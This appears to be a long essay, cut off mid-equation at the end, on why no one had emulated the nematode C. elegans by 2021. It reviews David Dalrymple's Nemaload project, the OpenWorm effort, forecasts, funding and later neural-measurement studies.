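# Why no one had uploaded a worm by 2021: David Dalrymple and other commenters on niconiconi's C. elegans post

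## The 2021 post and what it would mean to upload a worm

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means running a model of an entire nervous system on a computer so that it works as the original does. The usual first candidate is Caenorhabditis elegans, a transparent roundworm about 1 mm long, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. On 1 October 2021, a user called niconiconi asked on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, why nobody had yet emulated it. David Dalrymple (davidad on the forum), who had tried to emulate the worm at MIT a decade earlier in a project called Nemaload, was one of those who answered. Some commenters thought that hardly anyone had seriously tried, while others thought that the worm was harder to emulate than its neuron count suggests.

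### The worm as a first test

About two thirds of the worm's neurons are in its head, and the rest are in the tail and along a nerve cord that runs down the body. Each neuron has a name, and different worms have largely the same neurons. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) therefore propose, in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, combining recordings from many worms in one model.

John White, working in the biologist Sydney Brenner's research group, pieced together the 1986 map from five worms, according to *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Neuroscientists call such a map a connectome. They make it with electron microscopes, which work only on sliced, dead tissue, so it shows which neurons connect to which but not how strongly.

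The gap is easiest to see in the simple model that Jeff Kaufman, another LessWrong user, describes in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014). A neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ > θᵢ

Here xⱼ is the activity of neuron j and θᵢ is the threshold of neuron i. The synaptic weight wᵢⱼ is how strongly j affects i, positive if j excites i and negative if j inhibits it. A connectome shows only which weights can differ from zero. Their sizes, their signs and all the thresholds have to come from other data. Real worm neurons are more complicated than this model (most do not fire in millisecond spikes), so there are more unknowns.

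People who hope to emulate human brains care about the worm because they have few other ways to measure progress. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the steps towards a human emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and nobody was close to scanning one. Kaufman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking at Progress on C. elegans* (2011), a short review on LessWrong, that computers had been able to handle the worm's 302 neurons since at least 1986, and that 25 years should have been enough to emulate a worm if emulation was feasible at all.

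Kaufman found three attempts at a complete simulation and described them more fully in a blog post, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). NemaSys, at the University of Oregon in the late 1990s, planned to model the body, every neuron and all the senses, but the group never published a paper on the simulation. The Perfect C. elegans Project of 1998 got as far as an initial report. Hiroshima University's Virtual C. elegans project, around 2004, produced a simulated worm that backed away from a poke on the head. Its makers did not know the connection weights, so they used a machine learning algorithm to search for values that produced the right movement. Kaufman fairly called this "kind of cheating". Many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so a worm that backs away correctly is weak evidence that its weights resemble a real worm's.

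### Dalrymple's plan and his forecasts

Two people with their own projects replied to the 2011 review. Stephen Larson coordinated OpenWorm, an open-source effort to simulate the worm. OpenWorm had just published a structural model of all 302 neurons. Dalrymple thought anatomy was the wrong place to start. He wrote in the thread that a connectome is like a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left.

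He proposed to measure the components in living worms instead. An automated device would disturb a single neuron, record how the rest of the network responded, and pass the result to a statistical model. The model would select the next disturbance likely to be most informative, and the process would repeat thousands of times.

Two techniques, optogenetics and calcium imaging, made this thinkable. Optogenetics genetically alters neurons so that light can switch them on or off. Calcium imaging shows a neuron's activity using an engineered protein that glows when calcium flows into the cell, which happens when the neuron becomes active. Before these techniques, researchers had to place electrodes on a neuron by hand to measure its electrical properties, and could manage about three neurons at once. The worm suits optical methods because it is transparent, takes up foreign genes easily, and varies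 little genetically between individuals. Dalrymple also noted that the worm's body acts as a cylindrical lens and that its nervous system is three-dimensional with little symmetry, but he expected clever optics and computation to overcome these difficulties.

Disturbing neurons can help show which ones drive others. When two neurons are active together, one may be driving the other or a third may be driving both, and passive recording cannot distinguish these cases. Haspel and colleagues tested the value of disturbing neurons on an artificial network of 100 neurons. Longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat, but artificial disturbances improved them dramatically. The network was a simple linear one, so the result supports the principle but does not show how much data a real worm would require.

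For the real worm, they estimated that about 900,000 seconds of recording would be needed, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 animals. (That is 250 hours; the paper prints 250 days.) They thought one automated setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, so collecting the data would take a little under two years. Dalrymple had a similar timescale in mind in 2011, when he expected to finish in two to three years. But their estimate dates from 2023 and depends on equipment he did not have. The GCaMP6 calcium indicators, which became standard, appeared between 2013 and 2015, and SCAPE, the fast microscopy method that the 2023 plan relies on, appeared in 2015.

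Dalrymple said he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Gwern, a LessWrong regular, asked for predictions precise enough to enter on PredictionBook, a site where people log forecasts and later score them. Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist by 1 January 2020.

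Other users objected at once. One argued that 0.2% was too low a chance of failure, because a disaster disrupting civilisation within eight years might alone be that likely, and much smaller events could also stop a research project. Dalrymple replied that he put 0.04% on an event that disrupted neuroscience, or science or civilisation at large, and 0.16% on the worm "actually being so hard that it takes 8 years". He agreed that this was probably the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take, and said that knowing about the fallacy did not make it go away. Another user offered to bet against him at his own odds. A third put 90% on there being no emulation by 2015, because doctoral students tend to be optimistic in their first years.

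Dalrymple left a 24% chance of missing the 2014 date and a 0.2% chance of missing the 2020 one. By these figures, if the first deadline passed without success, the chance of still having no simulation five and a half years later was under 1%. He would hardly have counted missing the first date as a sign that the problem was hard. Kaufman was more cautious and guessed in the blog post that a worm simulation would take about ten years, which also proved too soon. By August 2026, 14 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus had estimated when a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system would reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour with 90% accuracy. Their estimate was 2050, though the group was small and the target was more exactly worded than Dalrymple's.

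Gwern recorded these forecasts on PredictionBook, although niconiconi regrets in the 2021 post that nobody did. Gwern's reply in the 2011 thread links to two entries, numbers 4123 and 4124, and a later commenter reported that both had been judged wrong.

### The 2021 post and its updates

The first version of niconiconi's *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021) retold this history and updated it. OpenWorm had no simulation that behaved like a worm. Larson had told CNN in 2015 that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way to where it needed to be, and niconiconi thought it had been stuck ever since. Dalrymple had left his project in 2012, and niconiconi could find no breakthrough from it. niconiconi repeated Kaufman's pessimism about human emulation and ended by asking what the "unsolvable difficulties" were. At that stage, the evidence for any such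 difficulties was the time that had passed and the two stalled projects.

niconiconi kept looking and added three updates. The first drew on Kaufman's 2014 post, in which he wrote that nobody knew how to read weights and thresholds from a living worm, or how those values change when the worm learns. It also quoted Dalrymple saying on Quora, the question site, that with a million dollars of seed money he would not have had to cancel when he did. niconiconi concluded that the recording technology was undeveloped and that there was no money to develop it.

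In the second update, niconiconi mentioned a talk at a 2020 workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The only account of the talk came from an attendee, who remembered the speaker saying that the attempt had failed for technical reasons, that the necessary technology could in theory now be built, and that nobody was interested in building it. In the third, within a week of publication, niconiconi directed readers to new comments, especially Dalrymple's explanation of why the field had attracted so little work and money.

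The explanation shifted from "unsolvable" to a lack of tools and funding. This diagnosis is more specific, and its technical half is well supported, since Kaufman, Dalrymple and later Haspel and colleagues all say that the data did not exist. The financial half came mostly from Dalrymple, who knew the project best but also had a failed forecast to explain. In a later note, niconiconi admitted to having missed both the 2014 review and the mention of the 2020 talk in the original search, though both were on LessWrong, and explained that the post was meant as a request for information, not a forecast.

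### What would count as success

A commenter called Lone Pine raised the more basic problem of how anyone could check a claim that published code perfectly simulated the worm. Friends of an emulated person could judge whether its speech sounded right, but a worm just wriggles and moves towards food. Gwern had similarly asked Dalrymple in 2011 how one would judge whether a simulation was "complete" or "functional". Dalrymple declined to draw up criteria, saying that writing an objective judging procedure takes months and that he would know what he wanted when he had it.

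Part of the trouble was that people had two goals in mind, simulating a worm and uploading one, and J Thomas Moros complained that niconiconi had conflated them. Simulating a worm means modelling a generic C. elegans that behaves, and ideally learns, as the species does. Uploading a worm means reproducing one particular animal, including what it has learned, which requires reading the weights, the thresholds and perhaps more from that individual. Dalrymple had also used both words for his project, calling it a "simulation" in his formal forecasts and the "upload project" elsewhere in the thread.

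Under this distinction, the later plan by Haspel and colleagues would produce a simulation, not an upload, even if it succeeded completely. They want a model that moves, feeds, lays eggs, defecates and mates as a worm does, and that responds to disturbances as a worm would. Their minimum goal excludes learning, because learning takes longer than the minutes-long recordings they can make in large numbers, and they would pool data from tens of thousands of animals.

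niconiconi answered Lone Pine with a test for uploading from Kaufman's *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in the opposite way. They would then scan and emulate worms from both groups, present the simulated stimulus, and see whether each emulation responds as its original did. A generic model, however lifelike, cannot pass because it has one set of weights and gives one response, which will be wrong for at least one of the groups. Passing requires information read from the individual worms. Kaufman also wanted the emulated worms to be able to learn in the same way afterwards, which a model with fixed weights cannot do.

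The training half of this test is already routine. Worms can smell butanone, a chemical that some bacteria give off. *Insulin Signaling and Dietary Restriction Differentially Influence the Decline of Learning and Memory with Age* (2010) reports that worms become more attracted to butanone when they are starved briefly and then fed in its presence, and that half an hour of training was enough for the full effect. In *Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses* (2023), Chandra, Farah and colleagues instead paired butanone with the absence of food, and the worms learned to ignore it.

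Scanning is the hard part, and there is little time to do it. Tran writes in *Icing Worms to Prolong Memory* that worms typically remember a smell for two or three hours. In experiments by Chandra and colleagues, repeated training followed by sleep extended this to as much as 24 hours. A scan like the one Dalrymple planned, which would disturb a living worm thousands of times, would have to finish before the memory faded and avoid teaching the worm anything new.

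A scan of preserved tissue would avoid the deadline if the memory leaves a physical trace that survives preservation. Moros cited a relevant experiment, Vita-More and Barranco's *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015). They exposed young larvae to the smell of benzaldehyde along with food, then cooled them in liquid nitrogen, some so fast that their water turned to glass instead of ice. They revived the worms and tested them as adults. In Vita-More's account, *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals* (2015), trained worms responded twice as strongly to the smell as untrained ones, whether or not they had been frozen. Alcor, a cryonics organisation with an interest in the result, paid for the work. If the result holds, something in the tissue stores the memory without continuous neural activity. Moros suggested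 running the same smell test on uploads of trained and untrained worms. That is a little easier than Kaufman's version, since a generic untrained model would already match one of the two groups.

Chandra and colleagues found a candidate for the trace. Sixteen hours after training, worms that remembered had weaker connections between AWC, the sensory neurons that detect butanone, and AIY, a pair of neurons that receives their signals. Under a microscope, a marker that glows where the two cell types meet was dimmer in these worms. At least some of the change was therefore visible in the structure, whereas Kaufman had assumed that worms learn by changing invisible weights on fixed connections. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read memories from a scan, but a difference between groups at one set of connections is far from a method for predicting what a single worm had learned. Synapses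 also may not hold the whole memory. According to *Nematode mind* (2025), small RNA molecules that silence a gene inside AWC also contribute when worms learn to avoid butanone, and a scan that recorded only connections would miss them.

A commenter called jacobjacob proposed less demanding tests. One was to damage the same neurons in a real worm and its emulation and see whether their behaviour changed in the same way. Another was to compare single neurons with their simulated counterparts before attempting the whole animal. A good generic simulation could pass both tests, so neither would prove that anyone had uploaded a worm. But they would expose the flaws in a model like the Hiroshima one, which its makers had tuned until it backed away from a poke. If a neuron were removed, weights that merely happened to produce the right behaviour would probably stop doing so, and the model would probably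 fail in a different way from the worm.

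## Neglect as the explanation, and Dalrymple's account of why Nemaload ended

A commenter whose LessWrong account no longer exists made the case for neglect. If an idea is feasible on paper and still fails, the commenter argued, either it has an enormous hidden difficulty or nobody has spent enough on it. The commenter's example was landing a rocket upright. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, and similar guidance could surely have landed a rocket at about the same time, yet SpaceX did not manage it until 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised in 1970 to land a rocket by 1980 and failed, its failure would have been weak evidence of how hard the problem was.

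The commenter also ruled out computing power as the obstacle. The commenter estimated that the worm would need about 0.003 trillion operations a second, allowing ten artificial neurons for each real one, while small embedded cards could do 200 to 300 trillion. (The formula is slightly off. A fully connected network of that size, updated 1,000 times a second, needs about 0.009 trillion, which doesn't affect the argument.) In the comments on his post *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (2012), Dalrymple likewise expected a simulated worm to run in real time on a laptop, with the graphics and physics taking more than five times as much computation as the worm's nervous system.

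On the remaining issue, data, the commenter asked whether Dalrymple had ever built his automated device for collecting it. If not, the commenter wanted to know whether he had met a difficulty that 100 people with a multi-million-dollar budget could not have overcome, or had simply lacked such a team and budget. niconiconi replied that Dalrymple had not built the device, and that funding was "a major factor".

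Another user, CraigMichael, corrected the rocket example. McDonnell Douglas's experimental DC-X landed upright in 1993, 22 years before SpaceX's landing, on a budget of $60 million in 1991 dollars, or about $117 million in 2021 dollars. The correction partly supports the commenter's argument, since a rocket landed upright once somebody paid for it. But the DC-X was a low-altitude test vehicle that never carried a payload to space, and it cost about a hundred times what Dalrymple thought he needed for the worm.

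The dilemma is also not strict, because a hard problem takes more money and people, so a project can be both difficult and underfunded. A commenter on *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* had already described worm research as technically difficult and, like most research topics, not well funded. It is more useful to ask how much an upload would have cost and whether anyone spent that much trying.

### How Nemaload ended

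Dalrymple replied in comments on 5 and 6 October 2021. He had received on the order of $10,000 from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and then $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The full budget was $1 million, and Thiel lost interest in seeing the project through. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but they suggest that Nemaload got roughly a tenth of its full budget.

Dalrymple did not say why Thiel lost interest. Another user asked, saying the reason might be interesting if Thiel had thought the decision through. Thiel's loss of interest would be evidence of a hidden difficulty if he had concluded that the microscopes were not good enough, but it would be little evidence of anything if he had simply moved on to something else.

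Nemaload was also young when it ended. In April 2012 Dalrymple said he planned to upload the worm for his doctoral thesis at Harvard, where he was still taking required courses and training in the lab. According to both niconiconi and Asterisk, he left the project that year. OpenWorm's history of the field dates Nemaload from September 2011 to October 2013 and says he was working for Twitter by June 2014. A comment under Kaufman's 2014 post says the project's GitHub page had not changed since April of that year. The comment also says Dalrymple contributed to a 2013 survey of ways to record from neurons, but the survey dealt mostly with what was theoretically possible and drew little on Nemaload's experiments.

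So Nemaload never ran the experiment that Dalrymple had designed it for. If he had disturbed neurons in thousands of worms and still failed to fit a model, that would have been strong evidence that the worm was hard to emulate. The project's end is instead mainly evidence about how hard it was to build the apparatus with the money he had.

On Quora, Dalrymple blamed a lack of money, while the 2020 workshop speaker, whom niconiconi took to be him, reportedly blamed "technical constraints". These explanations are compatible, since a better-funded project could have spent longer on its technical problems. A software engineer had asked him, under the 2012 post, whether he left because the worm was harder than expected or because he had found better ways to reach his goals. The second possibility falls outside the dilemma. Dalrymple returned to that page on 16 December 2021, linked to his October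 comments and said that he might write a proper retrospective at some point, "but not today".

### Why nobody took it over

Dalrymple admitted in October that he had been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, especially with the microscopy and machine learning of 2012. But he thought he had been more overconfident that other people would continue the work. He said they did very little from 2014 through 2017. Once or twice, an undergraduate spent a month looking into the idea during a summer internship with Ed Boyden, an MIT neuroscientist who had helped develop optogenetics. Dalrymple guessed that this made up 3–8% of the total global effort.

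Taken literally, that guess implies a tiny field. If one or two months of student work were 3–8% of the total, the whole world put in about 12 to 67 person-months over four years, equivalent to between a quarter of a full-time researcher and 1.4 researchers. The figure is only his impression, and he was no longer involved at the time. It also covers only work aimed at a machine for uploading worms. People neglected putting together the parts that such a machine would need, but other groups were developing the parts themselves, including the GCaMP6 indicators and the SCAPE microscope. According to OpenWorm's history, a team from MIT found a way to view all the worm's neurons at once in May 2014.

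Another user asked why Boyden's lab had not hired a doctoral student or a postdoc to do it, and whether the reason was money. Dalrymple said he could not be sure, and that it was hard to tell the real bottleneck from factors that merely accompanied it. His best explanation was that the project was risky for a life scientist's career. A life scientist can safely devote years to a project that advances one narrow specialism, will probably produce either a new finding or a tool other scientists want, and has a plausible link to a major disease. He thought Nemaload did badly on all three counts.

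It required advances in at least six fields: genetic engineering of the worm, integration of optical and electronic systems, computer vision, quantitative anatomy of the worm's nervous system, mathematical modelling, and automated design of experiments. A specialist in any one would have depended on progress in the others.

Success would not have had much scientific value either. Nemaload's final goal was essentially to pass Kaufman's test with differently trained worms. That would be a technical feat, but the scientific conclusion would be that neural dynamics somehow encode learned behaviour. Most neuroscientists already believe this, and Dalrymple thought the sceptics would be extremely hard to convince. The upload might also be a black box that nobody could learn from without further advances.

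Partial progress was worth even less. Dalrymple imagined a researcher who had recorded half the neurons and discovered that their activity predicts whether the worm is searching for food, which researchers can already tell by watching the worm. A half-finished machine wouldn't make a good methods paper either, because worm biologists had easier ways to run the experiments they wanted. They could engineer just the few neurons they cared about to glow, average the results over many animals, and hold the worms still in tiny channels. Holding a worm still disturbs its overall state, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to model every behaviour but much less to someone studying one circuit.

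Finally, the project had no clear path to medicine. Dalrymple wrote that C. elegans is not the preferred animal for studying any human neurological disorder, and that the technical solutions would not carry over to an animal with a bony skull or billions of neurons. He compared uploading a worm to landing on the Moon when the destination is Alpha Centauri. Some basic principles would carry over, and people learn from easier missions. But a critic could say it was more like climbing a tree to get to the Moon, and he found that objection hard to answer.

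A project with one or two of these advantages might still attract an ambitious postdoc in a famous lab. If it has none, Dalrymple argued, a supervisor has a duty to steer a young scientist elsewhere. Supervisors do not have the same duty towards summer undergraduates, which would explain why undergraduates were the ones who looked into it.

This account of academic behaviour is plausible, and it fits the odd detail about the undergraduates. But he was reconstructing events he had not witnessed, and he suggested that Adam Marblestone, who had been in Boyden's lab at the time, might know more. The account also leaves out private donors. Page and Thiel had backed the project without requiring publications or a link to Alzheimer's disease, so academic incentives cannot explain why their money ran out.

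Dalrymple soon qualified this account in a follow-up note. He wrote that the need for advances in several fields at once had been less of a problem since about 2018, and that a determined researcher could get round the low value of partial progress. As of 2020, Michael Skuhersky, a doctoral student in Boyden's lab, was working explicitly in this direction.

### What Dalrymple thought was feasible in 2021

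Dalrymple wrote that imaging had advanced, but he did not go as far as calling a worm upload feasible with modest funding. He reported "serious progress" over the last few years in recording the activity of the whole nervous system with enough detail and speed, and pointed to current work in Shanghai, Hefei, Wuhan and Beijing. Optogenetics was not new, because researchers had been using it in worms since 2005 and his 2011 plan already relied on it.

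He had found no published work that combined this imaging with controlled stimulation of single cells, which he believed was necessary for working out a functional model. He had proposed stimulating the cells with two-photon excitation, in which a light-sensitive protein responds only where it absorbs two photons at almost the same moment. That happens almost entirely at the laser's focus, so the beam can activate one neuron without activating those above and below it.

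The combination already existed on a small scale. Shipley (2013), in *Simultaneous optogenetic manipulation and calcium imaging in freely moving C. elegans*, describes an instrument that switched on some neurons while recording calcium in another as the worm crawled. It could target cells separately only if they were far enough apart, and most of the worm's neurons are packed into its head. The gap that Dalrymple identified was therefore one of scale. *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), posted less than a year after his comment, closed that gap. It measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

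The speed of this advance somewhat supports Dalrymple's view that the tools had become good enough. But the advance weakens his claim about incentives, because scientists found a large part of the Nemaload plan worth doing for its own sake.

Nobody in the thread gave a new cost estimate for the project. The 10⁶ dollars was the budget from the early 2010s, and the Quora remark was about what would have kept Nemaload going at that time. The thread therefore doesn't establish that about a million dollars would have paid for an upload in 2021, a conclusion that combines an old estimate with newer optimism about imaging. The estimate came from Dalrymple, who had also put a 99.8% probability on a simulation by 2020, and he gave no breakdown of it in the thread.

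### Whether money would have been enough

Dalrymple's remark on Quora supports the claim that Nemaload stopped for lack of money, but not the claim that more money would have made it succeed. A better-funded project might still have had to stop later.

His own list of six fields is the best reason for doubt. He presented it as a reason why academics stayed away, but it is also a description of a technical difficulty. He wrote that an upload needs every component of the machine, and needs them all to work at full specification. If each of the six advances had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of getting all six would be

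0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. For six independent advances to give the 76% that he assigned in 2011 to a simulation by mid-2014, each would have needed a chance of more than 95%. The advances were not really independent, since a better microscope makes the computer vision easier, but the sum shows how quickly small doubts add up in a project of this kind.

The budget looks small by the same standard. A million dollars would pay for ten years of one researcher's work, or less than two years for each field, assuming $100,000 a year per researcher and no spending on microscopes.

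The Asterisk essay, whose author is trying to build a worm simulation with newer tools, puts more weight on timing. It says that in 2013 the tools for seeing what happens inside neurons "either didn't exist, or weren't ready for practical use". The standard confocal microscope scans a sample point by point, which is too slow for following activity across many neurons. Light sheet microscopes illuminate a whole plane at once, but early versions also struggled with fast processes. A 2014 design called diSPIM doubled the speed by using two lens assemblies at right angles, each with its own light source and camera, and SCAPE was faster still.

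Supporters of the neglect explanation can rightly reply that funding brings tools sooner, but developing these tools would have cost more than Dalrymple's project. The Janelia Research Campus spent years developing the GCaMP6 indicators, and a million-dollar worm project could hardly have paid for that as well as its other work. Nemaload was therefore probably short of both money and tools in 2012. Neglect is a better explanation for the later 2010s, when the tools had improved and, if Dalrymple's impression is right, almost nobody was trying to combine them.

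### Why OpenWorm stalled

OpenWorm is a useful comparison because its volunteers kept working after Nemaload ended, but their work still stalled. Three commenters on the 2021 post gave different reasons for this.

delton137 had seen part of a four-hour online workshop with Larson in June 2021, run by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes whole brain emulation. From what delton137 called a dim recollection, part of the trouble was simulating the worm's physiology, including cells other than neurons. Volunteers had built a 3D model of the body, and Larson had described putting it in a simulated fluid and connecting it to a crude nervous system, so that it wiggled in a plausible way.

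Peter McCluskey had the impression that OpenWorm had never concentrated on emulation. He thought it had tried to be a general platform for biology, had attracted attention by raising vague hopes of helping with problems such as Alzheimer's disease, and had then been overwhelmed by complexity. OpenWorm's own accounts support him on the breadth of its aims. Its *Project Background* describes a simulation platform for complex neuronal activity, "starting with a digital worm". Larson told *Communications of the ACM* that known gene deletions in mutant worms could lead to models that predict disease. One of his colleagues expected to need supercomputers, partly because the team was simulating fluids particle by particle. OpenWorm's publications range from fluid mechanics and muscle to embryonic development. Dalrymple had wanted to simulate only the nervous system and enough of a body to test it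 in.

Neil Howard blamed a lack of money, arguing that OpenWorm had realistic goals but unrealistic funding, while the European Union's Human Brain Project had the reverse. Howard asked what OpenWorm could have done with $50 million over three years. OpenWorm raised $121,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in May 2014 and otherwise relied heavily on volunteers, some of them sponsored by Google's summer programme for student programmers. The Human Brain Project received about a billion euros, but it also missed its goals, which Asterisk calls "ambitious yet vague", so its example gives little reason to think that money alone would solve such problems.

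Larson gave another reason in conversations with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, no model yet captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system, partly because researchers were only just becoming able to measure that system well enough. For example, a very simple network could reproduce forward crawling, but the modeller had to retrain it to crawl backwards, and even then could not know whether it reversed as often as a real worm or for the same reasons.

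Asterisk likewise attributes OpenWorm's lack of progress to missing data, and this explanation is stronger than the other three. Better measurements would have helped with the physiology that delton137 mentioned, and even a narrower project than the one McCluskey criticised would have needed them. Larson argued in 2011 that building a simulation first would show experimenters which measurements were missing. This was reasonable, but it left OpenWorm dependent on other people to make those measurements. Howard's $50 million would therefore have helped most if OpenWorm had spent a good part of it on microscopes and living worms, as Dalrymple had wanted to do.

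## Whether the worm is harder to emulate than it looks

Some commenters on niconiconi's post suspected that the worm itself is hard to emulate, because a single neuron takes more computation to simulate than it seems to, or because no list of synaptic weights could describe how it behaves. These suspicions are easier to judge now than in 2021, because a group at Princeton has since made the measurement that Dalrymple said was missing.

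### Computing power

A user called slugbait93 thought the deleted commenter's estimate of 0.003 trillion operations a second too low, because imitating one neuron may take a whole network, with 5–8 layers of 256 artificial units. Eight such layers have seven sets of connections between them, each with 256² weights. For 302 neurons updated 1,000 times a second, that comes to

7 × 256² × 302 × 1,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹

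or 0.14 trillion operations a second, about 46 times the first estimate. The sum leaves out the layers that take in each neuron's inputs, and the extra work of processing signals over time. But the embedded cards that the deleted commenter had in mind can do at least 200 trillion, so the omissions would have to multiply the total more than a thousandfold before one card fell short.

As the arithmetic suggests, ordinary consumer hardware is enough to simulate the worm, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) ran models derived from OpenWorm on a single Intel research chip designed for spiking neurons. The largest model had all 302 neurons, and the chip ran the models 514 to 1,211 times faster than the usual simulation software. They checked the results against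 that software rather than a living worm, so their work made the models faster but no more like a worm.

### Changeable synapses and misleading averages

The user barak doubted that one number can describe a synapse, even when the worm is not learning, because a synapse's effect depends on recent activity and on the surrounding chemicals. Researchers would then have to measure each synapse under many conditions instead of once. barak thought this problem might be worse in the worm than in a mammal, since the worm's circuit is so small and highly optimised.

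The worm's chemistry partly supports the objection. Its genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release to influence one another, and about 150 receptors for them. Researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Some peptides act within seconds and others over hours. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* states that no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

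Another commenter wondered whether the real trouble was simulating even one neuron realistically. Nobody has the data to find out for most of the worm's neurons. In BAAIWorm, a detailed model from 2024, only five representative simulated neurons could be checked against electrode recordings. The properties of the others were derived by grouping neurons with similar functions.

slugbait93 raised a separate problem, which is that averaging over animals can fail. The example came from a 2002 simulation by Jorge Golowasch and colleagues of a neuron with five electrical currents. They varied the maximum strength of each current at random and kept the versions that fired one spike per burst. Then they built a neuron with the average strengths of that population, and it fired three spikes per burst.

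As a simpler example, suppose a neuron works properly only when the strengths of two currents multiply to 4, so that the working combinations lie along a curve. Strengths of 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1, but their average, 2.5 and 2.5, is off the curve because it multiplies to 6.25.

Plans for simulating the worm face this problem because they pool data from many animals. Even among worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. According to the Asterisk essay, the same neuron may also differ between worms in size or in how much charge it can hold. But the error comes from averaging the parameters, and researchers can pool data without doing that. They could, for example, fit separate parameters to each worm and look for rules that hold for all of them, though this requires more data from each animal.

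### Fitting a model to behaviour

RomanS proposed fitting a network to a worm's recorded behaviour. Filming a worm is much easier than measuring its synapses, but a network could match the behaviour without matching the mechanism that produces it. In slugbait93's example, many different combinations of currents produced the same one-spike burst.

Networks have the same freedom. In the simple model of a neuron, for example, doubling all the weights and the threshold never changes the neuron's behaviour. That ambiguity is harmless, but others matter. Suppose a worm backs away when something touches its head. The touch neuron might excite the neurons for backing up, or it might silence another neuron that normally holds them back. We couldn't tell these circuits apart from films of worms backing away, but removing the restraining neuron would make the second worm back up all the time. Izquierdo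 and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, therefore built an ensemble of models for one behaviour, steering towards a chemical.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, took this freedom to an absurd length. They connected a C. elegans connectome to a simulated fruit fly's body. The connectome received signals from the fly's senses, and a separate artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, but they called the result "biologically meaningless". The learning took place in the artificial network, not in the connectome, so that network was free to make up for whatever the worm's neurons lacked.

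Similar demonstrations with real fly connectomes spread online in September 2026. In one, a fly's brain appeared to play the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that the demo's maker had overtrained it on a single track and that it hardly used its visual input. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" when people train a very flexible controller on top of one.

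RomanS's proposal is more sensible than putting a worm's network in a fly's body, because both the network and the behaviour would belong to a worm. Recording more kinds of behaviour, including that of worms with missing neurons, would also rule out some wrong networks. But given the digital sphinx, realistic movement alone is very weak evidence that a network resembles the animal's.

Fitting a model to neural activity is more informative than fitting it to movement, because it constrains what happens inside the network. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on calcium recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, without modelling the worm's senses or behaviour. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based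 on how quickly the errors fell with more data.

### The missing measurement

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton measured how neurons in the worm's head respond to one another. They engineered worms whose neurons carried a calcium indicator, coloured markers for telling the neurons apart, and a protein that responds to purple light. They held 113 awake worms still for up to 40 minutes each, activating one neuron every 30 seconds with a two-photon laser and watching how the others responded.

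gwern had quoted the abstract of their conference talk, *A functional connectivity atlas of C. elegans measured by neural activation*, on LessWrong, which gave 10,438 pairs of neurons. The published paper covers 23,433 pairs, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of them (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The signal may have passed through other neurons on the way.

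Randi and colleagues compared these responses with a simulation based on anatomy, which took its synaptic weights from the connectome, its signs from gene expression, and its timing from common assumptions. Directly wired pairs were more likely to be functionally connected, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But many directly wired pairs showed no functional connection, and over all pairs the simulation's R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than giving every pair the average response.

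Wrong weights explained only part of the mismatch. When the researchers fitted the weights and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections in the connectome, the agreement improved but was still poor. They then tested 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides and some other chemicals outside synapses. The mutants' signals matched the anatomy better, though still poorly. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal passed in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that it travelled entirely outside synapses. These signals were about as fast as the others.

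The neuron RID shows what a connectome can miss. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB would not respond to it. They responded strongly in ordinary worms, and less strongly or not at all in the mutants. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID produces.

The experiment also supports barak. For each response, Randi and colleagues calculated a kernel k, which describes how activity in neuron j turns into activity in neuron i over the following seconds:

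xᵢ(t) = Σ_τ kᵢⱼ(τ) xⱼ(t − τ)

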